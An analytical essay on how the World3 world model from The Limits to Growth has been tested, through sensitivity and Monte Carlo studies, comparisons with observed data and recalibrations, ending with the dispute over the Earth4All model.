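Wil Thissen at Eindhoven University of Technology analyzed World3 one sector at a time. He belonged to Global Dynamics, a Dutch project that engineers started in 1972 to understand the world models rather than to criticize their assumptions or build new ones. In *Guidelines and Tools for Understanding Dynamic Models*, he argued that someone who understands a model should be able to explain its behavior in words and predict the effect of a change without running it.

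He concentrated on the stocks, because a model without stocks can't change over time. He also replaced the model's curves with straight lines that fit them near a given state. In this simplified model, every path is a sum of exponential curves, each with its own rate, and a positive rate means growth. An engineer can calculate these rates and see which stocks produce them.

Thissen found that World3's growth and later decline depend on only a few assumptions in the capital and resource sector. His linear simplification of the whole model confirmed that this sector leads the others. This partly answers the complaint about the hundred or so other relationships, since many of them can be wrong without changing the general course of the standard run. But it also makes the result depend heavily on those few assumptions, which must include the curve for the cost of obtaining resources, whose steep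 part is unobserved.

The other sectors matter more for different questions. Thissen (1978), in *Population in the Club of Rome's World3 Model*, found that the simulated population tends to grow exponentially unless scarce food restrains it, and that food production mainly determines how many people the world can support. In his study of the whole model, Thissen also looked for equilibria, states in which the stocks stay constant. He found that the largest population and food supply World3 can sustain are much lower than the Meadows team's separate assumptions about maximum values would suggest, mainly because pollution damages food production.

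So the doubtful pollution curves have little effect on why the standard run collapses but a large effect on how many people a stable world could feed. *The Limits to Growth* addressed both questions, and testing the curves only on the standard run would have missed their effect on how many people could be fed.

Thissen also used his findings to design a policy that made the model significantly more stable and was much simpler and less far-reaching than the one the Meadows team recommended. This result is more serious than a changed forecast because the policy met the modelers' own standard. A reader could accept every number in World3 and still reject some of the team's advice.

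### A million runs

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of World3's overall uncertainty until 2019. Heath and colleagues, at the University of Wollongong in Australia, rewrote the 1974 program in a modern language and checked that the new version reproduced the standard run. They then used Monte Carlo analysis, running the model a million times and drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values every time.

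The paper took its ranges from the data in the 1974 technical report where there were enough data. For other inputs, it set the standard deviation at 15 to 20 percent of the original value if they rested on intuition or a single source, 10 to 15 percent if they had two or three sources, and 5 to 10 percent if they had more. The paper calls these percentages "essentially arbitrary". This was unavoidable, since a single data point doesn't show how far off it might be, but it means that the test of World3's guesses depends partly on new guesses.

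Table functions needed special treatment because each consists of several points. In each run, the program drew one random number per table and used it to move all the table's points up or down together, each by an amount that depended on its own uncertainty. The new curve therefore looks much like the old one, so the method tests whether an effect is somewhat too strong or too weak but hardly tests whether the curve bends in the wrong place, such as whether pollution starts to shorten lives severely at 10 times the 1970 level instead of 50 times.

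These are the largest standard deviations they found, as a share of each variable's 1970 value:

| Variable | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Birth rate | 0.16 |
| Share of resources remaining | 0.20 |
| Food per head | 0.25 |
| Death rate | 0.41 |
| Population | 0.43 |
| Industrial output per head | 0.54 |
| Persistent pollution | 3.6 |

For population, a standard deviation of 0.43 means about 1.5 billion people. By 2030, 90 percent of the runs fall within a band 3.76 billion people wide, and some runs peak at more than 10 billion, compared with about 7 billion in the standard run. The comparison with 1970 exaggerates the uncertainty in pollution, because the index is 1 in 1970 but reaches about 11 in the standard run. A standard deviation of 3.6 is roughly a third of that peak. Pollution was still the most uncertain variable.

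The numbers are therefore poor forecasts, but Heath and colleagues report that the trends had nearly identical shapes in over 95 percent of runs. Of the 100 population paths they plotted as an example, most resemble the standard run, one stays low throughout, and two rise slowly until 2100 without any sudden fall.

Part of their evidence for the 95 percent is weaker than it looks. They point to the similar shapes of lines that connect the same percentile of the results in every year, such as the median. But different runs can make up the same line in different years. A population that leveled off at 4 billion in 1980 and stayed there would be the same size in 2100 as one that peaked at 8 billion and fell by half. The percentile lines can show that not many runs stay high, but they can't show whether a low population was stable or had collapsed. The plotted paths are better evidence, though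 there are only 100 of them.

Vermeulen and de Jongh avoided the collapse with three changes of 10 percent, while most of these million runs kept the same general course despite larger changes to some inputs. The results are compatible because Vermeulen and de Jongh chose changes that all slowed growth, whereas random errors usually cancel in part. If the three ratios in the formula for capital growth vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 percent, industry stops growing in about 6 percent of cases. With a standard deviation of 5 percent, it stops in about 0.1 percent. The probability of avoiding a collapse therefore depends heavily on the ranges that the testers had to choose and on whether the errors are independent. They might not be, since slower growth might come with both lower investment and less productive capital.

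The million runs also kept every input constant from start to finish, so they do not cover a world that changes course in, say, 1975 or 2030. Heath and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a further study in which society adopts stabilizing policies at an uncertain date.

### Why the shape survives

A growing demand on a fixed stock produces the same general result over a wide range of numbers. World3 starts with resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by a constant percentage, the stock lasts this long:

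| Yearly growth in use | 250-year stock | 500-year stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 125 years | 179 years |
| 2% | 90 years | 120 years |
| 4% | 60 years | 76 years |

The dates differ by more than a century, but the resources run out in every cell. Only a different kind of assumption, such as shrinking use or a renewable resource, changes that. World3 has other feedback loops, so its path is less simple, but its shape is stable for the same main reason.

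Heath and colleagues write that World3's lack of a separate sector for renewable resources makes a collapse "nearly guaranteed". They also suspect that such simplifications could cause larger errors than wrong parameter values. A million runs of the same equations can't reveal errors of that kind, so the stable shape is evidence about how World3 behaves and only indirectly about the world.

Adding renewables to a model doesn't necessarily remove the decline. An energy model by Dale and colleagues (2012) includes both renewable and non-renewable energy, and its total energy production still turns down sharply after 2060 despite strong growth in renewables. A structural test can therefore support the original conclusion as well as overturn it, but it requires a new model with its own uncertain assumptions.

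The runs also draw closer together late in the century, because by then most of the resource stock is gone and industry has fallen toward zero, which leaves the runs little room to differ. The narrower range doesn't mean that World3 is more reliable for 2090 than for 2040.

### Which inputs matter most

In *Validity and robustness of system dynamics global models* (2021), the French researcher Mathilde Jochaud du Plessix applied two newer methods to World3. She began with the Morris method, which improves on ordinary one-at-a-time tests with little extra computation. The computer picks a random combination of input values, changes one input by a fixed step, and records the effect. It keeps that change, does the same with the next input, and continues through the list. It repeats this from other random combinations. With 100 inputs and 20 starting points, the method takes 2,020 runs (20 ×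 101).

An input matters if its average effect is large. If its effect varies a lot between starting points, either the input interacts with others or the output doesn't change in proportion to it. The method can't be used to separate these two causes.

The second method, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, takes many more runs but can detect interactions. It divides the variation in a result among the inputs. An input's first-order index is the share of the variation that it causes alone, and its total index also includes the share from its interactions with other inputs. Suppose two inputs are each either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the result is their product. Knowing only the first input gives no information about the result, so its first-order index is 0. But once the second input is fixed, the first determines the result, so its total index is 1. A test that measured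 only separate effects would find no effect from either input.

The inputs that came out as most influential overlap heavily with the ones Vermeulen and de Jongh had found 45 years earlier:

| Input | Vermeulen and de Jongh | du Plessix | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed per dollar of industrial output | Yes | Yes | Economic ratio |
| Lifetime of industrial capital | Yes | Yes | Economic average |
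| Share of industrial output consumed | Yes | Yes | Economic ratio |
| Desired family size | Yes | Yes | Social norm, partly known from surveys |
| Life expectancy | Yes, its normal value | Yes | Demographic, but the normal value is a construct |
| Share of land harvested | Yes | Yes | Farm statistic |
| Reproductive lifetime | Yes | No | Biological |
| Land yield factor | Yes | No | Scaling factor for farm yields |
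| Natural fertility of land | Yes | No | Physical, with uneven data |
| Delay before persistent pollution takes effect | No | Yes | Soft, because the mixture has no single delay |

Most of the decisive inputs are ordinary economic, demographic or farming quantities, though the pollution delay is clearly soft and desired family size is partly so. The pollution index, which critics attacked most, affected the standard run less than three ratios that an economist could estimate from national accounts. These tests support Meadows, who had named the fixed ratio of capital to output as one of her main doubts.

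The soft variables could still matter, because a ranking depends on how far the tester moves each input. A 10 percent error is serious in the ratio of capital to output but trivial in the toxicity of all the world's pollution, which could easily be off by a factor of five. A tester has to combine the strength of each input's effect with the size of its likely error to find which one contributes most to the uncertainty. Every input in the table is also a single number, so a wrongly shaped table function wouldn't appear on either list.

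du Plessix also studied which feedback loops control the model at each moment. One of her methods calculates growth rates much as Thissen did, then measures how much each rate changes when a loop gets slightly stronger. In the capital and resource sector, the loop in which industry produces more industry drives the growth, and the decline follows because scarce resources leave less to invest. Food drives mortality, the standard of living drives births, and land degradation mainly determines food production in the long term. The instability in the pollution sector comes from outside it. She concluded that the Meadows team had explained its model's behavior correctly.

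Jochaud du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021), in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, extended the sensitivity and loop analysis to the whole model. They write that most early studies, Vermeulen and de Jongh's in particular, led to some incorrect conclusions because they assessed the input parameters too generically. Their one-page abstract doesn't specify which conclusions. The overlap in the table suggests that Vermeulen and de Jongh were largely right about which inputs matter, so any mistakes they made are probably in the conclusions they drew from those inputs.

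Other recent work searches World3 for good outcomes instead of measuring uncertainty. Heath (2021), in *Examination of the World3 Model and the Development of a Novel Model*, used an algorithm modeled on natural selection to look for the best trade-offs among seven goals for the future. Such searches can show that the equations allow a better future, but not how likely it is.

As a next step, du Plessix planned to replace the fixed share of output that people consume with one that depends on social and economic conditions. The fixed share is an ordinary economic ratio that statisticians could estimate fairly well for 1970. A variable share requires a rule for how much consumption people will give up as resources get scarce, and the 1970 accounts contain no information about that.

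## World3 against observed data, 2008 to 2026

Data from the years since 1970 provide a more direct test of World3 than sensitivity analysis does, because the model's curves for those years are projections that anyone can check.

Most people who compared World3 with observed data found a fairly close match, but they disagreed about which scenario matches best. A match is also hard to interpret because nearly all the data come from decades of growth, while the dispute is mainly about the collapse that follows in the model.

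### Thirty years the modelers hadn't seen

*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner 2008) was the first full comparison. Turner, who worked at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three scenarios from the book, using the original World3: the standard run, "comprehensive technology" and "stabilized world". In the "comprehensive technology" scenario, resources are practically unlimited, 75 percent of materials are recycled, and pollution falls to a quarter of its 1970 rate. The "stabilized world" scenario adds social policies, such as two-child families and lower consumption of material goods.

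Some of World3's results, such as population, can be compared directly with official statistics. For others, Graham Turner needed proxies, measured series that stand in for something nobody measures directly. Services per head in World3 means mainly health care and schooling, so he used electricity use per head and literacy rates. He used a UN index of industrial production for industrial output and calories supplied per person for food. He scaled most of the series to match the model in 1970, so the comparison tests growth after 1970, not absolute levels.

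By 2000 the standard run was within about 5 percent of the observed food supply per person and 15 percent of industrial output per person, and its population closely matched the UN's figures. The other scenarios fit the data less well. Services in the technology scenario were 35 percent higher than the electricity series and 80 percent higher than the literacy series, and population in the stabilized world scenario was about 25 percent too low.

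This is a success for World3, because the modelers chose their numbers before these events. The standard run was also more accurate on population than the simple projection in the opening chapter of *The Limits to Growth*.

Birth and death rates both fell faster than in the standard run, and its population figure was accurate partly because these two errors canceled. If a model has 30 births and 12 deaths per 1,000 people while the real figures are 26 and 8, population grows by 1.8 percent a year in both cases. The other two scenarios assumed policies that the world never adopted, so their poor fit is unsurprising and is weaker evidence. Turner wrote that the comparison tests the scenarios as much as the model.

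He summarized the fit with the root mean square deviation. Later researchers divided this by the average observed value, which gives the normalized root mean square deviation, or NRMSD:

NRMSD = √(average of (model − observed)²) ÷ average observed value

If the observed values are 100, 110 and 120 and the model gives 98, 113 and 126, the errors are −2, 3 and 6 and the NRMSD is 0.037, or about 4 percent. The errors in this example grow over time, but the NRMSD would be the same if they shrank, because it doesn't depend on their order.

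Turner's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014) extended the comparison to 2010 and again found that the standard run fitted best. Turner wrote that the agreement was "not a complete validation", because the key inputs and threshold assumptions still needed verifying. His institute was less careful on its web page for the paper, where it said he had found the book's forecasts accurate and told readers to expect the early stages of collapse soon if the world stayed on the same path.

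### Four scenarios that had barely separated

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, reached a different result with newer data and World3-03, the 2004 version of the model, which also calculates a human welfare index and an ecological footprint (the area of land that human activity requires). She compared data on ten variables with four scenarios. Three were the 2004 versions of the scenarios above, and the fourth was the standard run with twice the resources, which collapses from pollution instead of resource depletion.

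She calculated the NRMSD at five-year intervals, mostly from 1990, and applied two further tests to the last five years of each series:

value difference = (model − observed) ÷ observed

rate-of-change difference = (model's change − observed change) ÷ observed change

She accepted differences of up to 20 percent in value and in NRMSD, and up to 50 percent in the rate of change. Then she counted how often each scenario was the closest acceptable fit, allowing ties. The technology scenario was closest 7 times, double resources 6, the standard run 4 and the stabilized world 3. She also counted two fits whose differences in the rate of change, 62 and 64 percent, exceeded her limit. In her table these figures belong to the two leading scenarios, so their lead depends partly on her judgment.

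The differences between scenarios are small. Population is 6 percent below the observed figure in the standard run, 5 percent below in the double-resources and technology scenarios, and 11 percent below in the stabilized world. Herrington explains that in several cases the scenarios don't separate much until 2020, and that one more year of data could change which fits best.

A simplified calculation shows why they stay together for so long. Suppose that a world has either 250 or 500 years' supply of resources in 1970, and that use grows by 2 percent a year. The shares of capital come from World3's own table for the cost of obtaining resources:

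| Year | 250-year stock: amount left | Capital needed to obtain resources | 500-year stock: amount left | Capital needed to obtain resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 84% | 5% | 92% | 5% |
| 2020 | 66% | 5% | 83% | 5% |
| 2040 | 39% | 23% | 69% | 5% |

Up to 2020, both worlds use the same share of capital to obtain resources, so industry faces the same limits in each. Fifty years of perfect data on industrial output would therefore not show which one we live in. By 2040, one is in serious trouble while the other is still unaffected.

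This weakens one of her conclusions. The stabilized world scenario fitted the data least well, but often not by much, and she took this as a sign that it was "almost, but not yet, too late" to change course. In her version of that scenario, society changes its priorities in 2002, which didn't happen. The small gap shows that the data don't yet distinguish the scenarios, but it doesn't show whether a change in policy would still work in 2021.

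Her overall scores also hide a mismatch in food and welfare. For food per head, the rate-of-change difference is between −194 and −342 percent in all four scenarios. Any figure below −100 percent means that the model and the data were moving in opposite directions. The observed calorie supply was rising, so food per head was already falling in every simulation. The difference for the welfare index in the standard run is −152 percent, because simulated welfare was falling and observed welfare was not. A small observed change can exaggerate the size of these percentages, but it can't create the difference in direction.

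### What to measure instead of pollution

Nobody has a measured series for World3's persistent pollution, so everyone who tested it had to choose a proxy. Nebel, Kling and colleagues, in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, had the same problem when they refitted World3 to newer data in 2023. The choices differ quite a lot:

| World3 variable | Turner | Herrington | Nebel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
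| Industrial output | UN production index | UN production index; investment in buildings, machinery and infrastructure | UN production index |
| Services | Electricity per head; literacy | Education index; shares of world output spent on health and education | Education index |
| Nonrenewable resources | Fossil energy left, high and low estimates | Fossil energy left, two sets of estimates; 21 metals | Yearly use of fossil fuels |
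| Persistent pollution | Carbon dioxide in the air | Carbon dioxide above its 1900 level; plastic production | Carbon dioxide in the air |

For pollution, the standard run is 20 percent too low when measured against one of Herrington's proxies and 59 percent too high against the other. The other three scenarios give almost the same figures. Switching proxies therefore changes the result by 79 percentage points, while switching scenarios changes it by at most 3.

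The comparison also depends on how a researcher prepares the data. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose 27 percent, from about 326 parts per million in 1970 to 414 in 2020. Herrington first subtracted the 1900 level of 297, because pollution in World3 starts at zero in 1900. The remainder rises fourfold, from 29 to 117. The original series grows by about 0.5 percent a year, and the adjusted series by 2.8 percent.

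Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates of the concentration and mention no such subtraction. If they made none, their parameter search had to find values that made World3's pollution grow very slowly. They suspect their proxy may be why pollution peaks so late in their version.

Carbon dioxide is a doubtful proxy for World3's pollution index. Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026) point out in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* that the index represents persistent toxic chemicals, not greenhouse gases, although they fitted it to carbon dioxide data themselves. Because it is unclear exactly what the index refers to, no one can say which proxy is wrong.

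The proxy for resources has a similar weakness, because the fraction left depends on the estimate of the original stock. Turner used a low estimate of 60,000 exajoules of energy and a high one of 150,000. If the world had used 20,000 exajoules, 67 percent would be left by the low estimate and 87 percent by the high one. His data agree better with the standard run under the low estimate and with the technology scenario under the high one, even though the amount of fuel burned is the same.

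A researcher can get a misleading fit without acting in bad faith. Someone who tried five rising series for pollution and published only the closest would get an impressive fit to almost any rising curve. Turner and Herrington both reported results for several proxies instead of only the best one, so readers can see the spread.

### Refitting the model

Two of these teams went beyond comparing existing runs and calibrated World3, adjusting its parameters until its output fitted the data.

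Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, used no proxies for pollution or resources because, they argued, accurate data on physical limits don't exist. They started from the double-resources scenario of World3-03 and fitted 16 parameters to six data series for 1995 to 2012: industrial output, service output, population, birth rate, life expectancy and farmland. They adjusted the parameters one group at a time until the simulated curves matched the data. They did not run the model past 2012.

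The fitted model needs 3.64 dollars of industrial capital for each dollar of yearly output instead of 3. If 30 percent of output is invested and capital lasts 14 years, the higher ratio cuts the growth of capital from 2.9 to 1.1 percent a year. Pasqualino and colleagues interpret it as a sign that society had invested more in cleaner and more efficient technology. Diminishing returns to capital, which Donella Meadows suspected, could produce the same ratio. Services also turned out much larger than World3 had projected.

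Nebel and colleagues also used World3-03 but adjusted its parameters by computer. They fitted 35 selected parameters to eight series: the four in the table above plus population, food, human welfare and the ecological footprint. The data cover the last 50 years, or 30 for services. In each round, the program tried 60 values for every parameter, initially from half to one and a half times its starting value, then began the next round from the set with the lowest error. They measured error as a weighted average of the eight NRMSDs, with the most weight on population and the least on the four series in the table.

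The total NRMSD fell from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272, an improvement of 18 percent. The separate results are less even:

| Series | Standard run | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Services | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Nonrenewable resources | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Food per head | 1.06 | 1.11 |
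| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Three of the eight fits got worse, and the error for human welfare doubled. The errors for population, welfare and the footprint are measured in levels, while the other five are measured in yearly growth rates because the proxies and the model have different units. A score of 1.11 for food means that the typical error in its growth rate is larger than the average growth rate. Averaging that score with a 2 percent error in population gives a result that is hard to interpret.

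The parameters that moved most are nearly all lifetimes and delays:

| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before persistent pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Delay before health spending takes effect | 20 years | 38 years |
| Time to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Delay before people notice a food shortage | 2 years | 0.6 years |

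The largest change the paper reports is 662 percent, in the lifetime of capital. But the starting value of 2 years is almost certainly a mistake. With 3 dollars of capital per dollar of output, capital that wears out in 2 years would shrink by about 17 percent a year even if industry reinvested everything it made (1 ÷ 3 − 1 ÷ 2), so capital could never have grown in the standard run. The technical report gives 14 years, and if that was the real starting point, the change was about 9 percent.

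The longer pollution delay has a much larger effect. With an average delay of 116 years, most 20th-century pollution hasn't done any damage yet, so the search in effect switched off the pollution feedback for the period the data cover.

One of the smaller changes is odd for a different reason, because it raises the share of working-age people in the labor force from 75 to 102 percent. A program that minimizes error can produce such a value unless someone sets a limit on the parameter. Applying Forrester and Senge's test, that every parameter should correspond to something real, would have revealed the problem.

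### Different numbers, same history

Fitting 35 parameters to eight series is easier than it sounds. Each series has decades of yearly values, but they follow a smooth curve that three numbers (a level, a growth rate and a bend) describe fairly well. About 24 numbers therefore roughly describe all eight series, which is fewer than the 35 parameters. Costa-Alves and colleagues fitted 54 parameters to 22 series, but 14 of those series describe population, and several overlap. For example, yearly births equal the birth rate times the population.

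When there are more unknowns than facts, many sets of parameters can fit equally well. World3's pollution sector has a perfect example. It multiplies resource use by several constants, including the share of harmful material that escapes and the toxicity of that material. With these two alone, the calculation is:

pollution = resource use × share that escapes × toxicity

Suppose that resource use was 100, 120 and 150 units in three successive decades, and that measured pollution was also 100, 120 and 150. Then the share times the toxicity must be 1, but the data say nothing more about either of them:

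| Share that escapes | Toxicity | Fit to the data | Pollution at 150 units if filters cut the share to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | Perfect | 120 |
| 10% | 10 | Perfect | 60 |
| 20% | 5 | Perfect | 30 |

More data of the same kind won't help distinguish the three rows, because all three will fit them perfectly too. Only a separate measurement of escapes or toxicity would help. Until someone makes one, the estimates of what filters can achieve will still differ by a factor of four.

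Nebel and colleagues raised both constants, toxicity by 11 percent and the share that escapes by 10 percent. Raising either one alone by 22 percent would have given the same run.

This isn't limited to pollution. The two recalibrations began with the same version of World3 and ended with quite different values for some of the same parameters:

| Parameter | World3-03 | Pasqualino and colleagues | Nebel and colleagues |
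|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed per dollar of industrial output | 3 | 3.64 | 3 |
| Delay before families adjust to social change | 20 years | 26 to 28 years | 13 years |
| Delay before health spending takes effect | 20 years | 21 to 25 years | 38 years |
| Delay before people notice longer lives | 20 years | 24 to 28 years | 34 years |

The teams used different data and periods, so their results should differ somewhat. But one team concluded that families adapt more slowly than the modelers had assumed, and the other concluded that they adapt faster. The teams also disagreed on whether to change the ratio of capital to output, which is one of the inputs that affect World3 most.

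The result of a search can also depend on where it starts. Nebel and colleagues repeated their search with different values for the original stock of resources. It ended slightly below the usual stock when they started there, but when they started from twice as much, it ended between the usual and doubled values, with a slightly better fit. The stock largely determines when depletion begins to cause harm, and they couldn't determine its size from the data. Costa-Alves and colleagues found something similar when they tried 15 starting points. Their best fit was only about 3 percent better than the one from World3's own constants, and they suspect there are several separate best fits.

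Turner argued that World3 could not have forecast 40 years of data if it were as sensitive to its parameters as critics claimed. The modelers had calibrated the whole system at once, so each part acted as a check on the others. He also reported that the three changes of 10 percent that critics relied on only delay the collapse.

The argument about the whole system has some merit, because the model has to get population, food and industry right at the same time. But this requirement restricts combinations of values, not each value on its own, as he admitted. The good forecast also covers only the growth phase, when errors can cancel each other out.

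### Curves the data haven't reached

Some parameters can't affect the fit, because the world hasn't yet reached the conditions in which they matter. Costa-Alves and colleagues found that data for 1970 to 2020 can't determine how strongly pollution shortens lives, because simulated pollution stays below the level at which the effect begins.

A table of pollution's effect on life expectancy could match World3's up to ten times the 1970 pollution level, where life expectancy is 1 percent lower, and stay flat beyond that. Both tables would fit every observation so far, but at a hundred times the 1970 level, life expectancy would be 80 percent lower in World3's table and only 1 percent lower in the alternative.

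Pasqualino and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They calibrated the model twice, once with pollution and resource limits and once with unlimited resources and no persistent pollution. Both versions converged on the data, with almost the same economic parameters. Industry needed 3.64 dollars of capital per dollar of output in both, while services needed 0.577 dollars with limits and 0.579 without. The six data series from 1995 to 2012 therefore do not distinguish a world with these limits from one without them.

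The match between World3 and the data can't count as evidence for the limits, because a model without them matches too. This doesn't rule out limits, but the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere, such as geology, soil science or toxicology.

Two mismatches between World3 and the observed data come from the model's structure rather than from a guessed number. In the version that Costa-Alves and colleagues fitted, industrial output per head grows more slowly after 2000 than recorded output per worker, and no choice of constants fixed this. They blame the model's lack of steady productivity growth, which Freeman and Nordhaus had complained about in 1973. They also left resources out of the fit. The world's proved reserves grew during the period because companies found more than they extracted, while World3's stock can only shrink.

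### From 2015 to 2030

Turner wrote that in the standard run, industrial output per head starts to fall sharply around 2015, death rates rise from 2020, and population falls by half a billion people per decade after about 2030. He asked whether the 2008 financial crisis might be an early sign, although his data on industry ended in 2007.

The projected sharp decline in industry did not occur. Nebel and colleagues, whose data run several years past 2015, describe slower growth in the production index but no visible turning point.

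In the paper's recalibrated run, industrial output peaks around the present, at a higher level than in the standard run. Food and population also peak higher than in the standard run, and a few years later. Pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run, near the end of the century, though the paper describes this peak as higher in one place and lower in two others. Resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

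Nebel and colleagues point to some signs that this had begun. The world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, the UN's human development index started to fall after 2019, and its education index followed in 2021. The pandemic is a much simpler explanation, and they acknowledge that World3 can't reproduce such short-term events. The death rate has since fallen, and the human development index has passed its 2019 level.

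World population passed 8 billion in 2022 and is still growing. This doesn't count against the recalibrated run, in which population falls late, after industry and food. Neither industry nor food had gone into a lasting worldwide decline by 2025, but the forecast period for those declines runs until 2030, so the forecast hasn't failed yet.

Nebel and colleagues give reasons not to rely on the dates. Resources and pollution are the two possible causes of the collapse, and they are also the parts of the model hardest to compare with data. They warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's relationships hold only during growth. A six-year window seems hard to justify given those warnings.

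The collapse also keeps looking close because each refit of World3 uses data from a world that is still growing. The parameters have to produce growth up to the last year of data, so the peak lands near that year or after it. A team that refits the model in 2035, after nine more years of growth, would probably get a peak in the late 2030s and a fit at least as good. A forecast date tests the model only if people keep the parameters fixed until the date has passed.

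## The same dispute over Earth4All, 2022 to 2026

Fifty years after *The Limits to Growth*, Jorgen Randers, one of its four authors, presented another world model, Earth4All, and people began to argue about unmeasured quantities again. Randers, of the BI Norwegian Business School, built the model with several colleagues to support *Earth for All*, a report to the Club of Rome published in September 2022. *The Earth4All model of human wellbeing on a finite planet towards 2100* (Randers and Collste, 2022) presents it as a system dynamics model that runs from 1980 to 2100, with the wellbeing of the working majority as its main output.

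Earth4All gives social quantities a much larger part than World3 did. It divides people into workers, who spend most of what they earn, and owners, who can save and invest, and it calculates trust, social tension and the time governments need to carry out reforms. It leaves out nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution, the two things that most often end growth in World3. It uses global warming to represent environmental damage in general.

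The team ran two main scenarios. In "Too Little Too Late", people go on making decisions as they did from 1980 to 2020. In "Giant Leap", governments begin five sets of policies in 2022, on poverty, inequality, women's empowerment, food and energy, which the team calls turnarounds. Incomes grow in both scenarios, but wellbeing falls in the first and rises in the second. Earth4All presented the decline as a finding in a press release, *Rising inequality risks regional collapse and climate catastrophe*, which put average wellbeing 40 percent lower in the 2050s than in the 2020s.

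### How the wellbeing index works

Stoknes, Collste and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth4All scenarios*, described the model in a peer-reviewed paper. They took the components of wellbeing from the Wellbeing Economy Alliance, a network that wants economic policy to aim at wellbeing, and chose a measurable quantity for each. In the supplement to *The Earth4All scenarios*, Stoknes, Collste and colleagues print the equations. The index is the product of the five factors below, here with a set of invented inputs:

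| Factor | Equation | Example input | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and public services | Average of 1.65 × workers' income ÷ $15,000 and 2.01 × public spending per head ÷ $3,000 | $15,000 and $3,000 | 1.83 |
| Inequality | 1 − 0.6 × (owners' income ÷ workers' income ÷ 0.5 − 1) | Owners get 0.7 times what workers get | 0.76 |
| Warming | 1 − 0.58 × (degrees of warming − 1), kept between 0.2 and 1 | 1.35 degrees | 0.80 |
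| Progress | 1 + 6 × (yearly progress − 0.02) | None | 0.88 |
| Work | 1 + 0.5 × (share of people in the labor force ÷ 0.8 − 1) | 80 percent | 1.00 |

The index in this example is 0.98. Progress is the index's own recent growth, smoothed over nine years, so rising wellbeing makes people feel even better and stagnation makes them feel worse.

Most of the inputs are better measured than World3's pollution index. National accounts cover incomes and public spending, labor statistics cover participation, and temperature records cover warming. But some inputs are odd stand-ins. In the paper, income represents "dignity" and progress represents "participation as citizens".

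The strengths of the effects are much less certain than the inputs. The supplement gives constants such as 0.6 and 0.58 without a source. According to the supplement, fit to past behavior guided the rest of the model. The team plotted 16 quantities, such as fertility, energy use and savings, against output per head in different regions and drew broad curves through the data. The 16 don't include wellbeing, trust or tension, and the supplement's five main data sources don't include a survey of any of them, though the World Values Survey has included questions about trust in many countries since the 1980s.

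The equation for income also seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it is

exp(0.5 + ln(income ÷ 15))

with income in thousands of dollars. The exponential and the logarithm cancel, which leaves a straight line, so doubling income doubles the term. Yet the model's name for the constant 0.5 is "diminishing return", meaning that each extra dollar should add less than the one before. With a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign, doubling income would raise the term by 41 percent, and the term would be exactly 1 at the threshold of 15,000 dollars. That is probably what somebody intended. The equation for public spending has the same form.

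The limit on the warming factor is harder to explain as a mistake. The factor reaches its minimum of 0.2 at about 2.4 degrees of warming, so further warming does no more direct harm to wellbeing in the model. The team warns that its scenarios probably underestimate climate tipping points, and this limit is one reason they might.

Stoknes and colleagues report that the simulated Earth4All index has been falling since about 2000. The UN's human development index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, kept rising until 2019. The two indexes measure different things, so the contrast doesn't refute the Earth4All index, but it shows how much an index's trend depends on what the modeler includes.

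### From tension to slower government

Social tension in Earth4All depends on progress alone:

tension = 1 − 15 × (yearly progress − 0.02)

If wellbeing stagnates, tension is 1.3, the value the team also set for 1980. Trust adjusts over about ten years to the product of two table functions. One rises from 0 to 1 as public spending goes from nothing to 30 percent of world output. The other stays at 1 until owners' income reaches 0.6 times workers' income, then falls to 0 at 1.2 times.

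Together, trust and tension set how long a reform takes:

reform delay = 30 years × (2 − trust ÷ 0.6) × (tension ÷ 1.3)

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress | 2% | −1% |
| Tension | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Public spending, share of output | 30% | 24% |
| Owners' income ÷ workers' income | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Trust | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reform delay | 15 years | 45 years |

The delay determines how quickly several policies take effect. In Giant Leap, the renewable share of electricity rises from 23 percent in 2022 to 100 percent, at about 5 percentage points a year under the good conditions and 1.7 under the bad ones.

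Marie Jahoda of the Sussex group found a similar feedback missing from World3, but she expected worsening conditions to provoke action. In Earth4All, they divide people and slow governments down. Both effects happen, and the balance between them probably varies with the problem and the country. Stoknes and colleagues cite research on trust in government for the direction of the effect and call it a hypothesis. That research doesn't supply the 30 years or the slopes of the lines.

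The model also leaves the choice of policy targets to the user instead of simulating how governments decide to act. Trust and tension affect only how fast some of the targets take effect. Higher taxes and larger transfers to workers are presumably the policies a divided society would fight over most, but the equations phase them in over about five years however little people trust the state.

### The review and the replies

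In January 2024 Kristín Vala Ragnarsdóttir, an Icelandic earth scientist and member of the Club of Rome, sent the Club's two presidents a review, *Earth4All system dynamics model (E4A) and Earth for All book (EarthforAll)*, that she had written with three colleagues, two of them professors of system dynamics. In the version they revised that March, they concluded that nobody could repair the model and urged the Club to take it off the web and withdraw all papers that relied on it (Ragnarsdóttir, Sverdrup and colleagues, 2024).

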